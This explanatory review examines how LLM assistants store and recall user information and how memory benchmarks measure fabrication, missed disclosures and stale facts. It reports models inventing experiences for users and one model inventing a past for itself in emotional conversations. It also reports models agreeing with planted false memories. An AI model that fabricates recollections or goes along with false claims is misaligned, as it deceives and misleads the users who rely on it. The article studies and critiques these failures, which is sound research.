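# Long-term memory failures in LLM dialogue agents: invented, scattered and outdated user information

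## How chat assistants store and recall what users tell them

Long-term memory lets a chat assistant use what the user said in earlier conversations. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now have it, as do companion apps. People who talk with one assistant for months expect it to remember that they are vegetarian or that a deadline has moved. But assistants often describe experiences the user never had, miss things the user disclosed gradually or only hinted at, and give advice based on facts that are no longer true. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built a series of tests for these failures, mostly with simulated users. Interpreting the results requires knowing how this memory works, because the language model does not store or recall user information on its own.

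A large language model (LLM) produces its reply from the text in its context window, which is the amount of text it can read at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier messages stay in that window during a session, or one continuous conversation, but nothing carries over after the session ends. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model keeps a temporary cache of its computations, which disappears when the interaction ends. What a user said last month reaches the model only if other software puts it back into the context window.

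### Full history, retrieval and stored notes

Marta, an invented user, tells her assistant in January that she works night shifts as a nurse, and asks when to sleep and exercise around them. In March she mentions that she drives to her father's flat every day. In April she asks which tablets can be crushed into food, and in May how to fit a grab rail in a rented bathroom. In August she writes that she starts on Monday as the nurse at a primary school, and asks for packed lunch ideas. Between these sessions are around two hundred others, on recipes, a broken boiler and television. Together, all these sessions make up her history. In October she opens a new session and asks which gym classes would fit her week.

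The simplest solution is to put all her past sessions, or as many as fit, in the context window before the question. Researchers use this as a test condition called full history. No selection step can lose information, but the model has to find two relevant sessions among two hundred and work out that the August session overrides the January one. It also takes more computation as the text grows with every session. Uddin and colleagues call it impractical in realistic settings and often counterproductive, citing earlier work on how models handle long inputs.

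Retrieval gives the model less text to process, because software searches past sessions for passages relevant to the current message and supplies only those. Engineers also call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search usually ranks passages by closeness of meaning, so it can miss relevant ones. Marta's question about gym classes is close in meaning to the January exchange about exercise and night shifts but has little in common with a request for packed lunches. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *STALE* that standard retrieval favours similarity over working out what is true now, so it may return an old memory that a later message has made useless.

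A memory system does more of the work in advance. It is software that writes notes about the user from conversations, updates them and retrieves them later. In January it would extract "works as a nurse" and "works night shifts" and store each as a memory. In August it should compare the new information with its notes, keep the first and replace the second. In October it gives the model the notes relevant to the gym question. Notes are short enough for a user to read and correct, which nobody would do with two hundred transcripts. But the model receives notes in place of the conversation, so it can't use anything the extraction step left out unless the software can also go back to the original sessions.

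In the simplest version there is no search at all. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write it as a formula. Let M = {m₁, …, mₙ} be the set of stored memories about a user, each a short text, and let q be the user's new message. The model then receives

p = [M ∥ q]

where ∥ means joining one text to the other. Marta's notes go in as a list of bullet points, her question about the gym follows, and the model generates its reply from the two together. Under this arrangement the model has nothing to check a note against. If the list still contains "works night shifts", no other text in the window contradicts it.

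The arrangement also puts every note in front of the model, whether or not it is relevant to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the effect of this on 18 models. In 200 of their cases, the question came from one area of life and some of the notes from another, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) checked whether the irrelevant notes had influenced the reply. The median failure rate was 53%. The researchers had searched for combinations of notes and questions that provoke the fault, so the figure measures susceptibility, not the failure rate in everyday use.

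### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

Pulipaka and colleagues treated the simple form as the current norm, based partly on system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) that people had extracted from the products. The companies' own help pages describe a wider mix of approaches.

ChatGPT has two memory systems, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The older one keeps a list of saved memories, which are details the user asked it to keep or the software selected as useful. The newer one continually revises a broader summary. With either system, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It searches the chat history only when earlier context seems likely to improve the answer.

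Claude combines notes with retrieval. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it saves notes by topic during a conversation, and paying users can also ask it to search their old chats. Claude previously summarised conversations after they ended, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Some Enterprise customers still have the older version, which refreshes its summary every 24 hours. Under the new system, Marta's August message should reach the notes before her next conversation, whereas under the old one, a chat that same evening might still use the outdated information about her night shifts.

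Gemini uses past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights". It adds any instructions the user has saved and, for eligible users, information from other Google services.

Some gaps in these notes are deliberate, so an assistant with no record of a user's illness may be working as designed. By default, Claude stores nothing on health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Users can allow it to store such information, but Anthropic excludes a few items altogether, including government ID numbers and immigration status. Google, by contrast, warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats when its Memory setting is on. All three products offer a temporary or incognito mode for conversations that should leave no notes.

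How much of this Marta can see depends on the assistant. Claude lists every topic, and she can open, edit or delete each one. ChatGPT shows her a memory summary, which she can correct by typing, and sometimes lists sources below a reply. OpenAI cautions that the summary leaves things out and that the sources may not include every factor behind a response. Gemini gained a comparable page in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes details sorted into categories such as relationships, work and preferences, with editing controls and a record of past changes. The page is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge also found it working on a free account elsewhere.

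Deleting a fact takes more effort than correcting one because copies of it are stored in several places. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory saved from it, so the user has to remove both, along with any file or connected app that contains the same information. The option "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source. Claude's notes also remain after the conversations they came from are deleted, whereas in the older Enterprise version, deleting a conversation changes the summary. In Gemini, the user deletes a past chat to stop its use. If the fact came from a connected app, Google asks the user to delete the chats and disconnect the app, since doing only one leaves a copy that Gemini can still access.

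In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) told Gemini to remove the information that Ellis had two cats. Gemini could then no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, but it could still report that Ellis had changed something about cats.

### What goes wrong

A fabrication is a statement about the user's life or past conversations that nothing in the history supports. Suppose Marta, who has never mentioned a sister, asks what she said about her sister's wedding, and the assistant describes a speech she gave there. The correct response is abstention, or telling her that the history does not contain the answer. The opposite fault is an omission, a failure to store, retrieve or use something the user did say. Fabrications can arise well before anyone asks a question, when a memory system writes a false note. The assistant may repeat that note for months, and it will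 look to the model like any other.

The second problem is that users sometimes reveal information in pieces or only by implication. Marta never writes that she looks after her father, but she mentions the daily drive, the tablets and the grab rail in three different months. This is fragmented disclosure, in which information about one matter arrives in pieces over several sessions. It is also implicit disclosure, because the conclusion follows from her messages without being stated. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. One user might explicitly name four debts in four sessions, leaving the system only to add them up, while another might imply a death in a single message by asking for help with a card for the first Father's Day without Dad. A system that looks only for plainly stated facts will handle the debts better than the implied death.

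A user state is the set of facts, circumstances and preferences that hold for the user at a given time. Marta's state changed in August, and from then on "works night shifts" was a stale memory, one that was once true but no longer is. She didn't say that she had stopped working nights, but her new job implied it. Chao and colleagues give a similar case, in which a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Unlike a fabrication, a stale memory has support in the history, so a grader who only checks whether the user ever said it will mark the answer as correct.

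### Errors in the notes and errors in the answer

Suppose the assistant recommends gym classes at eleven in the morning, which would have suited a night worker but is useless to a school nurse. The memory system may have failed to update its notes in August, so the model reasoned correctly from an outdated record. Or the notes may have been right, but the model failed to apply them. It is also possible that the right note was stored but the search did not return it, so the model could not use it.

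These failures look identical to the user but need different repairs, since a stronger model will not recover a fact missing from the notes, and better notes will not help if the model does not use them. Researchers can tell the failures apart by reading the notes, or by giving the model a correct set and checking whether the mistake persists. PersistBench takes the second approach and supplies the stored memories as input, so all its failures arise when the model answers. Chao and colleagues report that systems often retrieve the updated evidence but fail to act on it, which is also a fault that occurs after storage and search.

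Anecdotes from real use rarely allow this kind of diagnosis. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, recalls running a mock stock-market exercise with an assistant and making clear that it was only for fun. Almost six months later, while Grush was planning real investments, the assistant brought up one of the pretend holdings and reported how much it had gained. The assistant's stored note may have left out that the exercise was a game, or the model may have ignored that part of an accurate note. Grush could not have told which without seeing what the software had stored.

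### The tests of 2024

Two test sets from 2024 shaped how researchers measured memory before the most recent work. LoCoMo, by Maharana and colleagues, tests whether models can answer questions about long dialogues spread over many sessions and summarise the events in them. LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, uses conversations between a user and an assistant, which LoCoMo does not, and has much longer histories, of up to a million tokens. It also includes questions about information that the user later updated.

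Critics object that the questions in LoCoMo and LongMemEval require little of the history, and that both benchmarks give little attention to changes. Uddin and colleagues found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from no more than two past sessions, with averages of 1.3 and 1.9 sessions respectively. Such a question would ask Marta's assistant where she works, rather than ask it to combine information from her messages in March, April and May. They also found no updates or deletions in LoCoMo and at most two before any question in LongMemEval.

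That session count does not by itself show that the facts were explicit, but Chao and colleagues' comparison of test sets supports that part of the criticism. They report that neither LoCoMo nor LongMemEval requires a model to infer something the user only implied. LongMemEval does test contradictions between old and new information, but only when the user says outright that something has changed.

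Both groups of critics were introducing rival tests and had reason to stress what the older ones lacked. Their counts are also a poor measure of difficulty. Finding one sentence in a million tokens is hard even when the sentence is plain, and an assistant that cannot find what the user said cannot make inferences from it. The objection is to concluding from a high score that a system which can find stated facts also keeps an accurate picture of the user. Chao and colleagues still used some of the older material, filling out the long histories in their own test with sessions from LongMemEval.

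## Invented user experiences in emotional support conversations: ES-MemEval

People who turn to an assistant for comfort rarely explain everything again. They mention a bad week and expect the assistant to know which earlier event made it bad. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such conversations. In some of them the models had no memory at all, yet several still received middling scores for remembering the user's past.

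### The simulated users and the three tasks

EvoEmo, the data set used in the test, contains 401 sessions with 18 simulated users, or about 22 sessions per user over 15 months. Sessions average only 600 tokens, so a user's complete history is roughly 13,300 tokens, a small fraction of the longest histories in LongMemEval. This length should be a minor obstacle for a current model, though it hampered the smaller models in this test.

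For each simulated user, Chen and colleagues took several conversations from ESConv, an older collection of short support chats between real people, and wrote a profile to fit them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then drafted a timeline of events and extended it twice, to about 25 events per user. It also wrote the new sessions, using the current event, the profile and summaries of related earlier sessions. Graduate students corrected the results. Each simulated user starts as a composite of different people from ESConv, and the continuity comes from the timeline that GPT-4o and the students added.

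In the paper's example, a user feels overwhelmed by a sister's engagement. The reaction makes sense only to someone who remembers the breakup the user described months earlier. An assistant that doesn't remember it might offer polite advice on wedding stress that fails to address the breakup.

The test has three tasks. The largest has 1,209 questions, divided fairly evenly among five abilities. Most ask for facts (information extraction), the order and causes of events (temporal reasoning), contradictions between statements (conflict detection), or the user's traits and states (user modelling). The remaining 225 questions have no answer in the history, so the model should abstain. GPT-4o graded each answer 0, 1 or 2. The second task has 125 items, each asking for a summary of one theme across several sessions. The third has 34 dialogue scenarios, in which GPT-4o plays the user for about 20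 turns and the model under test plays the supporter.

The example of the sister's engagement is more typical of the summaries than of the questions. Chen and colleagues found that most questions depend on several utterances within a single session, while the summaries often combine information from several sessions. A good score on the questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can connect things a user said months apart.

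### Conversations without memory

Chen and colleagues tested three models that anyone can download (Mistral-8B, Phi-3-Medium and Mistral-24B) and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. In the dialogue scenarios, they ran each model under three conditions: with only the current session, with the full history, and with four retrieved past sessions. GPT-3.5-turbo's 4,000-token context window held less than a third of an average history.

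GPT-4o then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for long-term memory. A separate measure, observation recall, is the share (0 to 1) of relevant facts about the user that the replies used.

| Model | Memory rating: none | Full history | Retrieval | Observation recall: none | Full history | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 2.42 | 4.53 | 4.63 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 2.90 | 3.68 | 4.37 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
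| Mistral-24B | 1.42 | 4.37 | 4.90 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.95 | 4.68 | 4.63 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

A model that has seen none of the user's past should score close to 1 for long-term memory. Without any history, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 2.95, while the more capable GPT-4o scored 1.84. Chen and colleagues attribute the high scores largely to these models making up plausible experiences for the user, which the judge mistook for memories.

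Suppose Marta tells an assistant without memory that her father has had another bad night. The assistant could say that it can't see their earlier conversations and ask what happened, or it could say that it remembers how frightened she was when he fell in the spring. If Marta never mentioned a fall, the second reply is a fabrication, but in a transcript it looks just like accurate recall. Under the condensed instructions printed in the paper, the judge lowers the memory score for omissions, inaccuracies and vague references. The honest reply loses points for its omission, but the invented fall loses points only if the judge can check it against Marta's history, and the condensed instructions do not mention a history. GPT-4o's lower rating may therefore reflect better behaviour.

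The paper contains no count of invented statements, however, and a model can score above 1 in other ways. The simulated user reveals a good deal about the past over twenty turns, and a model that repeats some of it later in the same session may appear to remember it. A general remark such as "you've been through a lot this year" also helps, because it fits almost anyone who seeks emotional support. To separate these cases, someone would have to read the transcripts and mark each claim about the user as said in the session, guessed correctly or made up. Fabrication is a likely explanation for the 2.95 score, but the study did not test it directly.

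Observation recall should be harder to inflate with invented experiences. The researchers listed true statements about the user from earlier sessions that were related to the scenario. At each turn, Mistral-24B judged which statements were relevant to the user's message and whether the reply used them, explicitly or implicitly. An invented fall doesn't raise the score unless it happens to match a statement on the list. GPT-3.5-turbo's lead over GPT-4o almost disappears on this measure (0.26 against 0.23), which fits the idea that much of what had earned high memory ratings was untrue. But the two models with the lowest memory ratings also had the lowest recall, so the ratings probably didn't depend on invention alone.

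The recall scores do not reflect memory alone, since all five models scored at least 0.20 without access to past conversations. Retrieval added between 0.04 and 0.15, with Phi-3-Medium rising only from 0.25 to 0.29. Chen and colleagues regard the higher scores without memory as mostly the result of hallucinated experience. Ordinary sympathy could also produce them, because a kind sentence about loneliness "implicitly" uses the fact that the user is lonely.

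*We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) closed this loophole in a test of companion characters. Its judge gives credit only for details or actions that are specific to the shared history and that the model could not have inferred from the latest message, so generic empathy and echoing the user don't count. A model that received exactly the right memories used them properly in only 50.65% of cases, although it answered 96.67% of direct questions about the history. GPT-4o's perfect 5.00 in ES-MemEval would be hard to repeat under this standard. A weakness of the companion test is that its direct questions count an abstention as wrong, so a model gains nothing by admitting ignorance instead of guessing.

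### Abstention with retrieved text

The 225 unanswerable questions measure fabrication more directly, since a model that gives a substantive answer has gone beyond the history. Chen and colleagues compared scores on these questions, out of 2, with full history and with retrieval. Retrieval raised the scores of the open models, from 1.20 to 1.43 for Mistral-24B, from 0.43 to 0.63 for Mistral-8B and from 0.63 to 0.73 for Phi-3-Medium. GPT-3.5-turbo changed little, from 0.80 to 0.77. GPT-4o, which abstained best of the five models with full history, fell from 1.67 to 1.30. If every answer had earned either 0 or 2, that would be a fall from about 84% correct to 65%.

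Chen and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text may have made GPT-4o overconfident. This is plausible because their software returned four sessions for every question, whether or not any of them contained the answer. If Marta asked what she had said about her sister's wedding but had never mentioned it, the search would still return the most similar sessions, perhaps including one about a cousin's wedding, and the model might use that to answer.

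But the experiment does not test this explanation. It did not measure confidence or vary how relevant the retrieved sessions were, and the paper does not trace GPT-4o's wrong answers back to those sessions. Retrieval also gave the model less text and selected that text for its resemblance to the question. Less text alone might account for the open models' gains. Mistral-8B scored 0.42 over all questions with a window of 20,000 tokens and 0.56 with 2,000. GPT-4o had less trouble with long histories, so it may have benefited little from the shorter text while still being misled by sessions that resembled the question.

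Part of GPT-4o's drop may also come from its phrasing. The word overlap between its replies to these questions and the reference answers fell from 66.7% to 12.7%, much more steeply than the judge's grades did. Some replies may have declined to answer but used different words from the reference answers. Counting them would require reading the individual replies.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models passages containing a planted false answer. Of the 2,350 replies in which the models answered instead of abstaining, 59.6% repeated the planted answer and 4.3% gave the correct one instead. This supports part of the explanation, since it shows that supplied text can displace what a model would otherwise say. However, a planted answer is more misleading than a session on a similar topic, and these models were much smaller than GPT-4o.

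Models also answer too readily when the text contains no trap. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), models were told to reply "I don't know" if the supplied text was insufficient, but 35 of 39 were far more prone to answer without enough information than to abstain when they had enough. Some of these answers came from the models' general knowledge, and in most model families the larger models relied on it more.

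General knowledge doesn't include how many siblings a particular user has, so a model that relies on it will give a typical answer. *MemGuard* (2026) includes this kind of error in its classification of false answers about users. In one of its examples, the search finds nothing about siblings and the model replies that the user has two. In another, the memory contains only a remark that commuting takes time, and the model infers that the user prefers remote work. Better search would not prevent the sibling error, because the memory contains nothing about siblings. The commuting error starts from a real memory, so it is closer to what Chen and colleagues suspect in GPT-4o.

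The closest test of their suspicion is *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), which includes 200 questions that assume a false but plausible memory of the user's life. It scores how well models resist agreeing with the false memory, with 100 for complete resistance. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.45 without memory, 26.80 with retrieval and between 22 and 24 with three memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26.40 without memory and 15.90 with retrieval. Two Qwen models also did worse with memory than without it.

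These results support, with some reservations, the view that access to memories makes fabrication more likely. In OP-Bench, the user introduces the false claim, so part of the failure is a tendency to agree with users. A model without memory also has an easier task, because it can truthfully reject every claim by saying it has no record of earlier conversations, while a model with memory has to check the claim against its memories. Still, Hu and colleagues found that models gave the memory text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Presentation also affects memory use, which changed by 10 to 14 points in *RealCompanion* (2026) when the heading above the supplied text was switched between "relevant memories" and "recent conversation".

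### How much of a conversation to retrieve

A search can return single turns, rounds (a user's message with the reply) or whole sessions. Chen and colleagues compared the three using Mistral-24B, whose best score across all questions was 1.15 with turns, 1.20 with rounds and 1.27 with sessions. They conclude that whole sessions suit emotional support because relevant information is sparse and becomes meaningful only in combination. This makes sense when users disclose things in fragments, because a line such as "it happened again on Sunday" has little in common with any question and can't be understood without the messages around it.

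Whole sessions may also score higher because they contain more text. At the data set's average lengths, four sessions come to about 2,400 tokens, while thirty turns or fifteen rounds come to fewer than 800. Comparing turns with rounds is fairer, since thirty turns contain as much text as fifteen rounds. Fifteen rounds scored 0.05 higher than thirty turns, and ten rounds scored 0.07 higher than twenty turns, but five rounds tied with ten turns. Keeping an exchange together appears to help a little, but much of the advantage of sessions may come from the amount of text.

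Sessions had no advantage when the paper measured word overlap with the reference answers: four sessions scored 18.8%, ten rounds 20.4% and twenty turns 20.3%. Longer, more explanatory answers could have less overlap without being worse, so the judge's grades are probably the better guide. The comparison still rests on one model and small differences, and the paper gives no margins of error.

When the search retrieved thirty turns, it found 94.2% of the turns that contained evidence, but the answers were worse than when it retrieved four sessions, which covered 65.0% of the relevant sessions. These percentages are not strictly comparable because one counts turns and the other counts sessions. They do suggest that a model can receive nearly every relevant turn and still misread the user because it lacks the surrounding conversation.

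Retrieval helped least with questions about time and about the user as a person. With retrieval, GPT-4o scored 1.46 on both information extraction and conflict detection, but only 1.20 on temporal reasoning and 1.19 on user modelling, barely above the 1.13 it scored on each of those two with the full history. Phi-3-Medium scored 0.68 on temporal reasoning both with and without retrieval. A question about what led to what may require several sessions that share no vocabulary, and similarity search is bad at finding them. The reference answers for user modelling are also interpretations, so a sensible answer in different terms may earn only partial credit.

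Retrieval greatly improved the summaries, which depend more on combining sessions. GPT-4o extracted the events from each model's summary and matched them against those in the reference. On a combined measure of the share of reference events a summary contained and the share of its own events that matched, Mistral-24B rose from 26.8% with full history to 48.1% with retrieval, and GPT-4o from 38.8% to 49.4%. Even with retrieval, only 46.0% of the events in GPT-4o's summaries matched the reference. The rest may include both fabrications and true events that the reference left out, and the scores do not distinguish between them.

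### Whether comfort depends on memory

GPT-4o also rated the dialogues for personalisation and emotional support. Chen and colleagues conclude that emotional support depends less on memory than personalisation does, because a supporter can use general strategies such as reassurance. If so, an assistant could comfort people without pretending to know them.

The published ratings do not confirm this. Averaged over the five models, moving from no memory to retrieval raised personalisation by 1.54 points and emotional support by 1.73. Emotional support rose more than personalisation in every model except Mistral-8B. This is partly because the instructions ask for empathy "explicitly grounded in the Seeker's experiences and emotions", which makes the support score depend on memory. The ratings show only the weaker result that models without memory still scored above the bottom of the scale for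 emotional support, between 2.53 and 3.32. Their personalisation scores were higher, between 2.79 and 3.79.

In *ENPMR-Bench*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied which memory a supporter should bring up. They built 1,872 short dialogues in Chinese, each around one memory from a simulated user's past. The user expresses distress without naming the need behind it. Working with human experts, they used Maslow's hierarchy of needs to decide which type of memory would help. For example, a lonely user should hear about a relationship, and a user who has lost direction should hear about a goal, a strength or a past success.

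In one case, a designer named Lin Xiao has shown photographs on an environmental theme at a charity event and met a cold response. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a memory itself, it praised his talent for turning scrap into art. Once the researchers supplied the prescribed memory, about a professor who admires his mix of design and environmental ideas, the model suggested that Lin Xiao talk to the professor.

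The best semantic search system ranked the prescribed memory first in under 10% of cases and in the top ten in 46.4%. GPT-4o rated the empathy of replies by the open model DeepSeek-V3 at 4.38 out of 5 with the best retrieval and 4.91 with the prescribed memory. Human raters also scored replies higher with the prescribed memory (4.63) than when the model chose a memory from a shortlist (4.23). The gains are modest, but as in the ES-MemEval ratings, replies seemed more caring when they drew on the right part of the user's past.

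Fu and colleagues' figures probably overstate how badly search performs. GPT-4o wrote each dialogue around a prescribed memory, so a different memory that would have comforted the user just as well counts as a miss. The rules about needs come from psychological theory, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that these rules work best in practice. The test also requires the assistant to recall something in every reply, so it can't measure when a user would rather not hear about the past.

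### GPT-4o as author, user, judge and contestant

ES-MemEval used GPT-4o in almost every part of the benchmark. GPT-4o drafted the timelines and wrote the new sessions, questions and dialogue scenarios. It then simulated the user, scored the conversations and was itself one of the models tested. With either full history or retrieval, it gave its own conversations 5.00 for each of memory, personalisation and support.

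Other results in the study make those perfect scores hard to believe. GPT-4o with retrieval used 38% of the facts that mattered most, as measured by observation recall. When it graded its own summaries of the same users, it gave them 2.93 out of 5. GPT-4o may favour its own style, but it also gave high dialogue ratings to other models, such as Mistral-24B with retrieval, which received 4.90 on all three scales. The ratings can't show which memory method works better because nearly every conversation with memory is at the top of the scale.

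However, self-preference does not explain the result without memory. In that setting, GPT-4o rated its own conversations far below those of GPT-3.5-turbo, so any bias in its own favour would have narrowed the gap.

Chen and colleagues compared the judge with human raters on 50 questions, 40 summaries and 30 dialogues. Agreement on the questions was good, with a weighted kappa of about 0.7 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). On dialogues, kappa was 0.57 with full history and 0.19 with retrieval. The 0.19 is partly an artefact, because almost all the human scores were at the top of the scale. The judge and the raters gave exactly the same score in 86.7% of cases with retrieval. A more serious problem is that every check used Mistral-24B with access to past conversations, so the judge was not checked on conversations without memory, where telling recall from invention mattered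 most.

It is also unclear how many conversations the dialogue ratings cover. The judge gave whole-number scores, but the averages include 2.95 and 1.84, which no set of 34 whole numbers can produce. The ratings therefore can't come from exactly one conversation for each of the 34 scenarios. Nearly all the averages would fit 19 conversations. If there were only 19, a few unusual transcripts could noticeably shift a model's average.

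### Newer models and current products

All five models in ES-MemEval date from early 2025 or before, and some model families have since become much less likely to answer when they don't know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on obscure facts. When GPT-4.1 and its smaller version failed to give the right answer, they gave a wrong one 98–99% of the time instead of declining. The small GPT-5 models did so only 3–4% of the time, Claude models averaged 11%, and Gemini 3 Flash was at 35%. These questions were about the world, not the user, and a model that declines to guess a date may still act as if it remembers a user who expects it to. But the change is large enough that GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.95 is a poor guide to what a current assistant would do.

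*Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes a reasoning model that invented a past for itself in emotional conversations, such as volunteering on a youth crisis line, when users shared an experience and invited it to respond in kind. It did this on about 40% of turns, and on 22% when the prompt described it as a plain assistant. Telling the model that it had no past reduced the rate to 1%. Inventing its own past is a different fault from inventing the user's, but both can make a reply seem more personal. Adding a similar instruction to ES-MemEval's condition without memory would be a simple way to test whether GPT-3.5-turbo's rating falls towards GPT-4o's.

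*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), a privacy audit, provides the closest evidence from commercial products. In June and July 2026, the researchers entered invented personal details into free accounts on five assistants, deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked for the details again. Some prompts demanded just the value within 60 seconds. Claude withheld the details in 99.1% or 95.5% of replies, depending on how the researchers had first entered them. ChatGPT did so in 86.8% or 84.0%, and Replika, a companion app, in 75.5% or 70.2%.

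The remaining replies included true details that had survived deletion, which was the researchers' main concern. They may also include inventions, but the audit's leakage rate counts only details that match the original, so it would miss a made-up birthday. The audit still shows that current assistants often decline to answer when they lack the information, even under pressure. Requests for a birth date or a diagnosis are in one respect a harsher test than emotional support, but they are easier in another because privacy rules give the model a separate reason to refuse.

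A model may be safer with no memory than with a wrong one. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) led eight models into errors, mostly in arithmetic, then gave them either no notes or a note with the wrong result but not the figures behind it. With no notes, the models tended to abstain. With the bad note, four of the eight confidently repeated the wrong result, even after a correction that pointed to the mistake. The OpenAI and Anthropic models abstained in both cases until Kwon made them fill in a form with no option to decline. They then entered the wrong result from the note between 72% and 100% of the time. A shopping total is much simpler than a user's life, but a memory system that stores a false conclusion about Marta and discards her words would also leave the model without the information it needs to correct the error.

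## False and missing entries in memory systems: HaluMem

ES-MemEval grades only what the model finally writes, which leaves open whether a mistake began in the notes or in the answer. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, a test first released in November 2025, write the steps from conversation to answer as

M = U(E(D)),  y = A(R(M, q), q)

Here E extracts notes from the dialogue D, U updates older notes, and M is the resulting memory store. R searches for notes relevant to the question q, and A is the model that writes the answer y.

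HaluMem has separate reference results for three of these four steps: the notes the software should have written after each session, the changes it should have made to older notes, and the right answers. Chen, Niu and colleagues don't score search separately because they regard it as a matter of relevance that rarely introduces invented content. They tested memory systems that developers build into their own assistants: Mem0 (in a standard and a graph version), Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory and Zep. They did not test the built-in memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

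### Twenty simulated lives

The data describe 20 simulated users over 10 to 20 years of their lives. The researchers drafted a profile of each user, had GPT-4o refine it, and planned the user's career moves, illnesses and changes of taste. They then listed the facts each session should add and generated conversations to match. One user, Martin Mark, is a director at a health consultancy. He likes Labradors until he spends time with a friend's golden retriever.

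In the medium version, each user has about 69 sessions and 160,000 tokens of conversation. The long version adds unrelated exchanges, such as questions about bleach or geometry, within and between the original sessions to reach a million tokens per user. The facts and the 3,467 questions stay the same, so any drop in scores should come from the extra text.

HaluMem contains 14,948 reference memories, of which 3,122 update an earlier one. The total appears to include 2,648 false details planted as traps, which leaves about 12,300 that a system should store. Eight annotators checked 700 sessions from the medium version and judged 95.7% of the items correct. They required each memory to have explicit evidence in the dialogue, so the test largely omits changes the user never states.

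### What the scores count

Suppose one of Marta's sessions contains ten facts worth storing and four false details that the assistant states. The software writes twelve notes. Six capture a fact in full, two capture part of a fact, three repeat the assistant's false details, and one has no basis. Five older notes also need changing, and the software corrects two, gets one wrong and misses two. A model then answers 20 questions from the notes. It answers 11 correctly, gives false information in 4, and in the other 5 answers incompletely or says "I don't know" when the answer exists.

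| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | facts captured in full ÷ facts worth storing | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Accuracy | marks for support in the dialogue ÷ notes written | 11 ÷ 12 = 92% |
| False-memory resistance | planted details ignored ÷ planted details | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Wrong updates | wrong changes ÷ changes due | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Missed updates | missed changes ÷ changes due | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
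| Wrong answers | answers with false information ÷ questions | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| Missing answers | incomplete or absent answers ÷ questions | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |

GPT-4o assigns the scores. For accuracy, it gives a note 1 if the dialogue or the reference list fully supports it, 0.5 if they support part of it and 0 if they support none of it. The three false details in the example get full marks for accuracy because the assistant's words are part of the dialogue and nothing in the session contradicts them, so only the resistance score reflects the problem.

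HaluMem also measures weighted recall, which gives important facts more weight and partly captured facts half marks. In the medium version, Mem0 scored 65.03% on weighted recall and 42.91% on plain recall. Chen, Niu and colleagues infer from such gaps that the systems prioritise important facts, but the half marks could produce the same gap even if the systems did not.

### False details from the assistant

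The planted details, or distractors, are false claims that resemble true ones. In one example from the paper, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores the false name, Mark. More often, the user doesn't react to the false detail.

In a real conversation, a user may have ordinary reasons not to correct an assistant's mistake. If the assistant wrongly says that Marta's brother can cover the weekends, she may let it pass because she wants to know about the tablets. Software that reads the whole transcript could then record "has a brother who helps at weekends". An experience invented to comfort someone, of the kind that Chen, Lu and colleagues suspected in ES-MemEval, could enter the notes in the same way. HaluMem measures whether such false details enter the notes,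 but it does not trace them into later answers.

| System | Recall: medium | Recall: long | Resistance: medium | Resistance: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.07% | 81.90% | 44.94% | 28.85% |
| Supermemory | 41.53% | 53.02% | 51.77% | 36.86% |
| Mem0 | 42.91% | 3.23% | 56.80% | 87.65% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.28% | 2.24% | 55.70% | 88.36% |
| Memobase | 14.55% | 6.18% | 80.78% | 85.39% |

Zep is missing because it offers no way to list the notes from a given session. Among the other systems, those that captured the most facts also stored the most falsehoods. In the long version, MemOS captured 81.90% of the reference memories but resisted only 28.85% of the distractors, while Mem0-Graph captured 2.24% and resisted 88.36%. A system that stores nothing would resist 100%, so Mem0-Graph's score does not show that it filters out falsehoods well. It wrote 1,866 notes in the long version, down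 from 16,230 in the medium one, although the long version has six times as much text.

Chen, Niu and colleagues take this collapse as a sign that the software handles irrelevant text badly. Cutting off or dropping long inputs would cause the same collapse, and the published totals do not distinguish between the two explanations.

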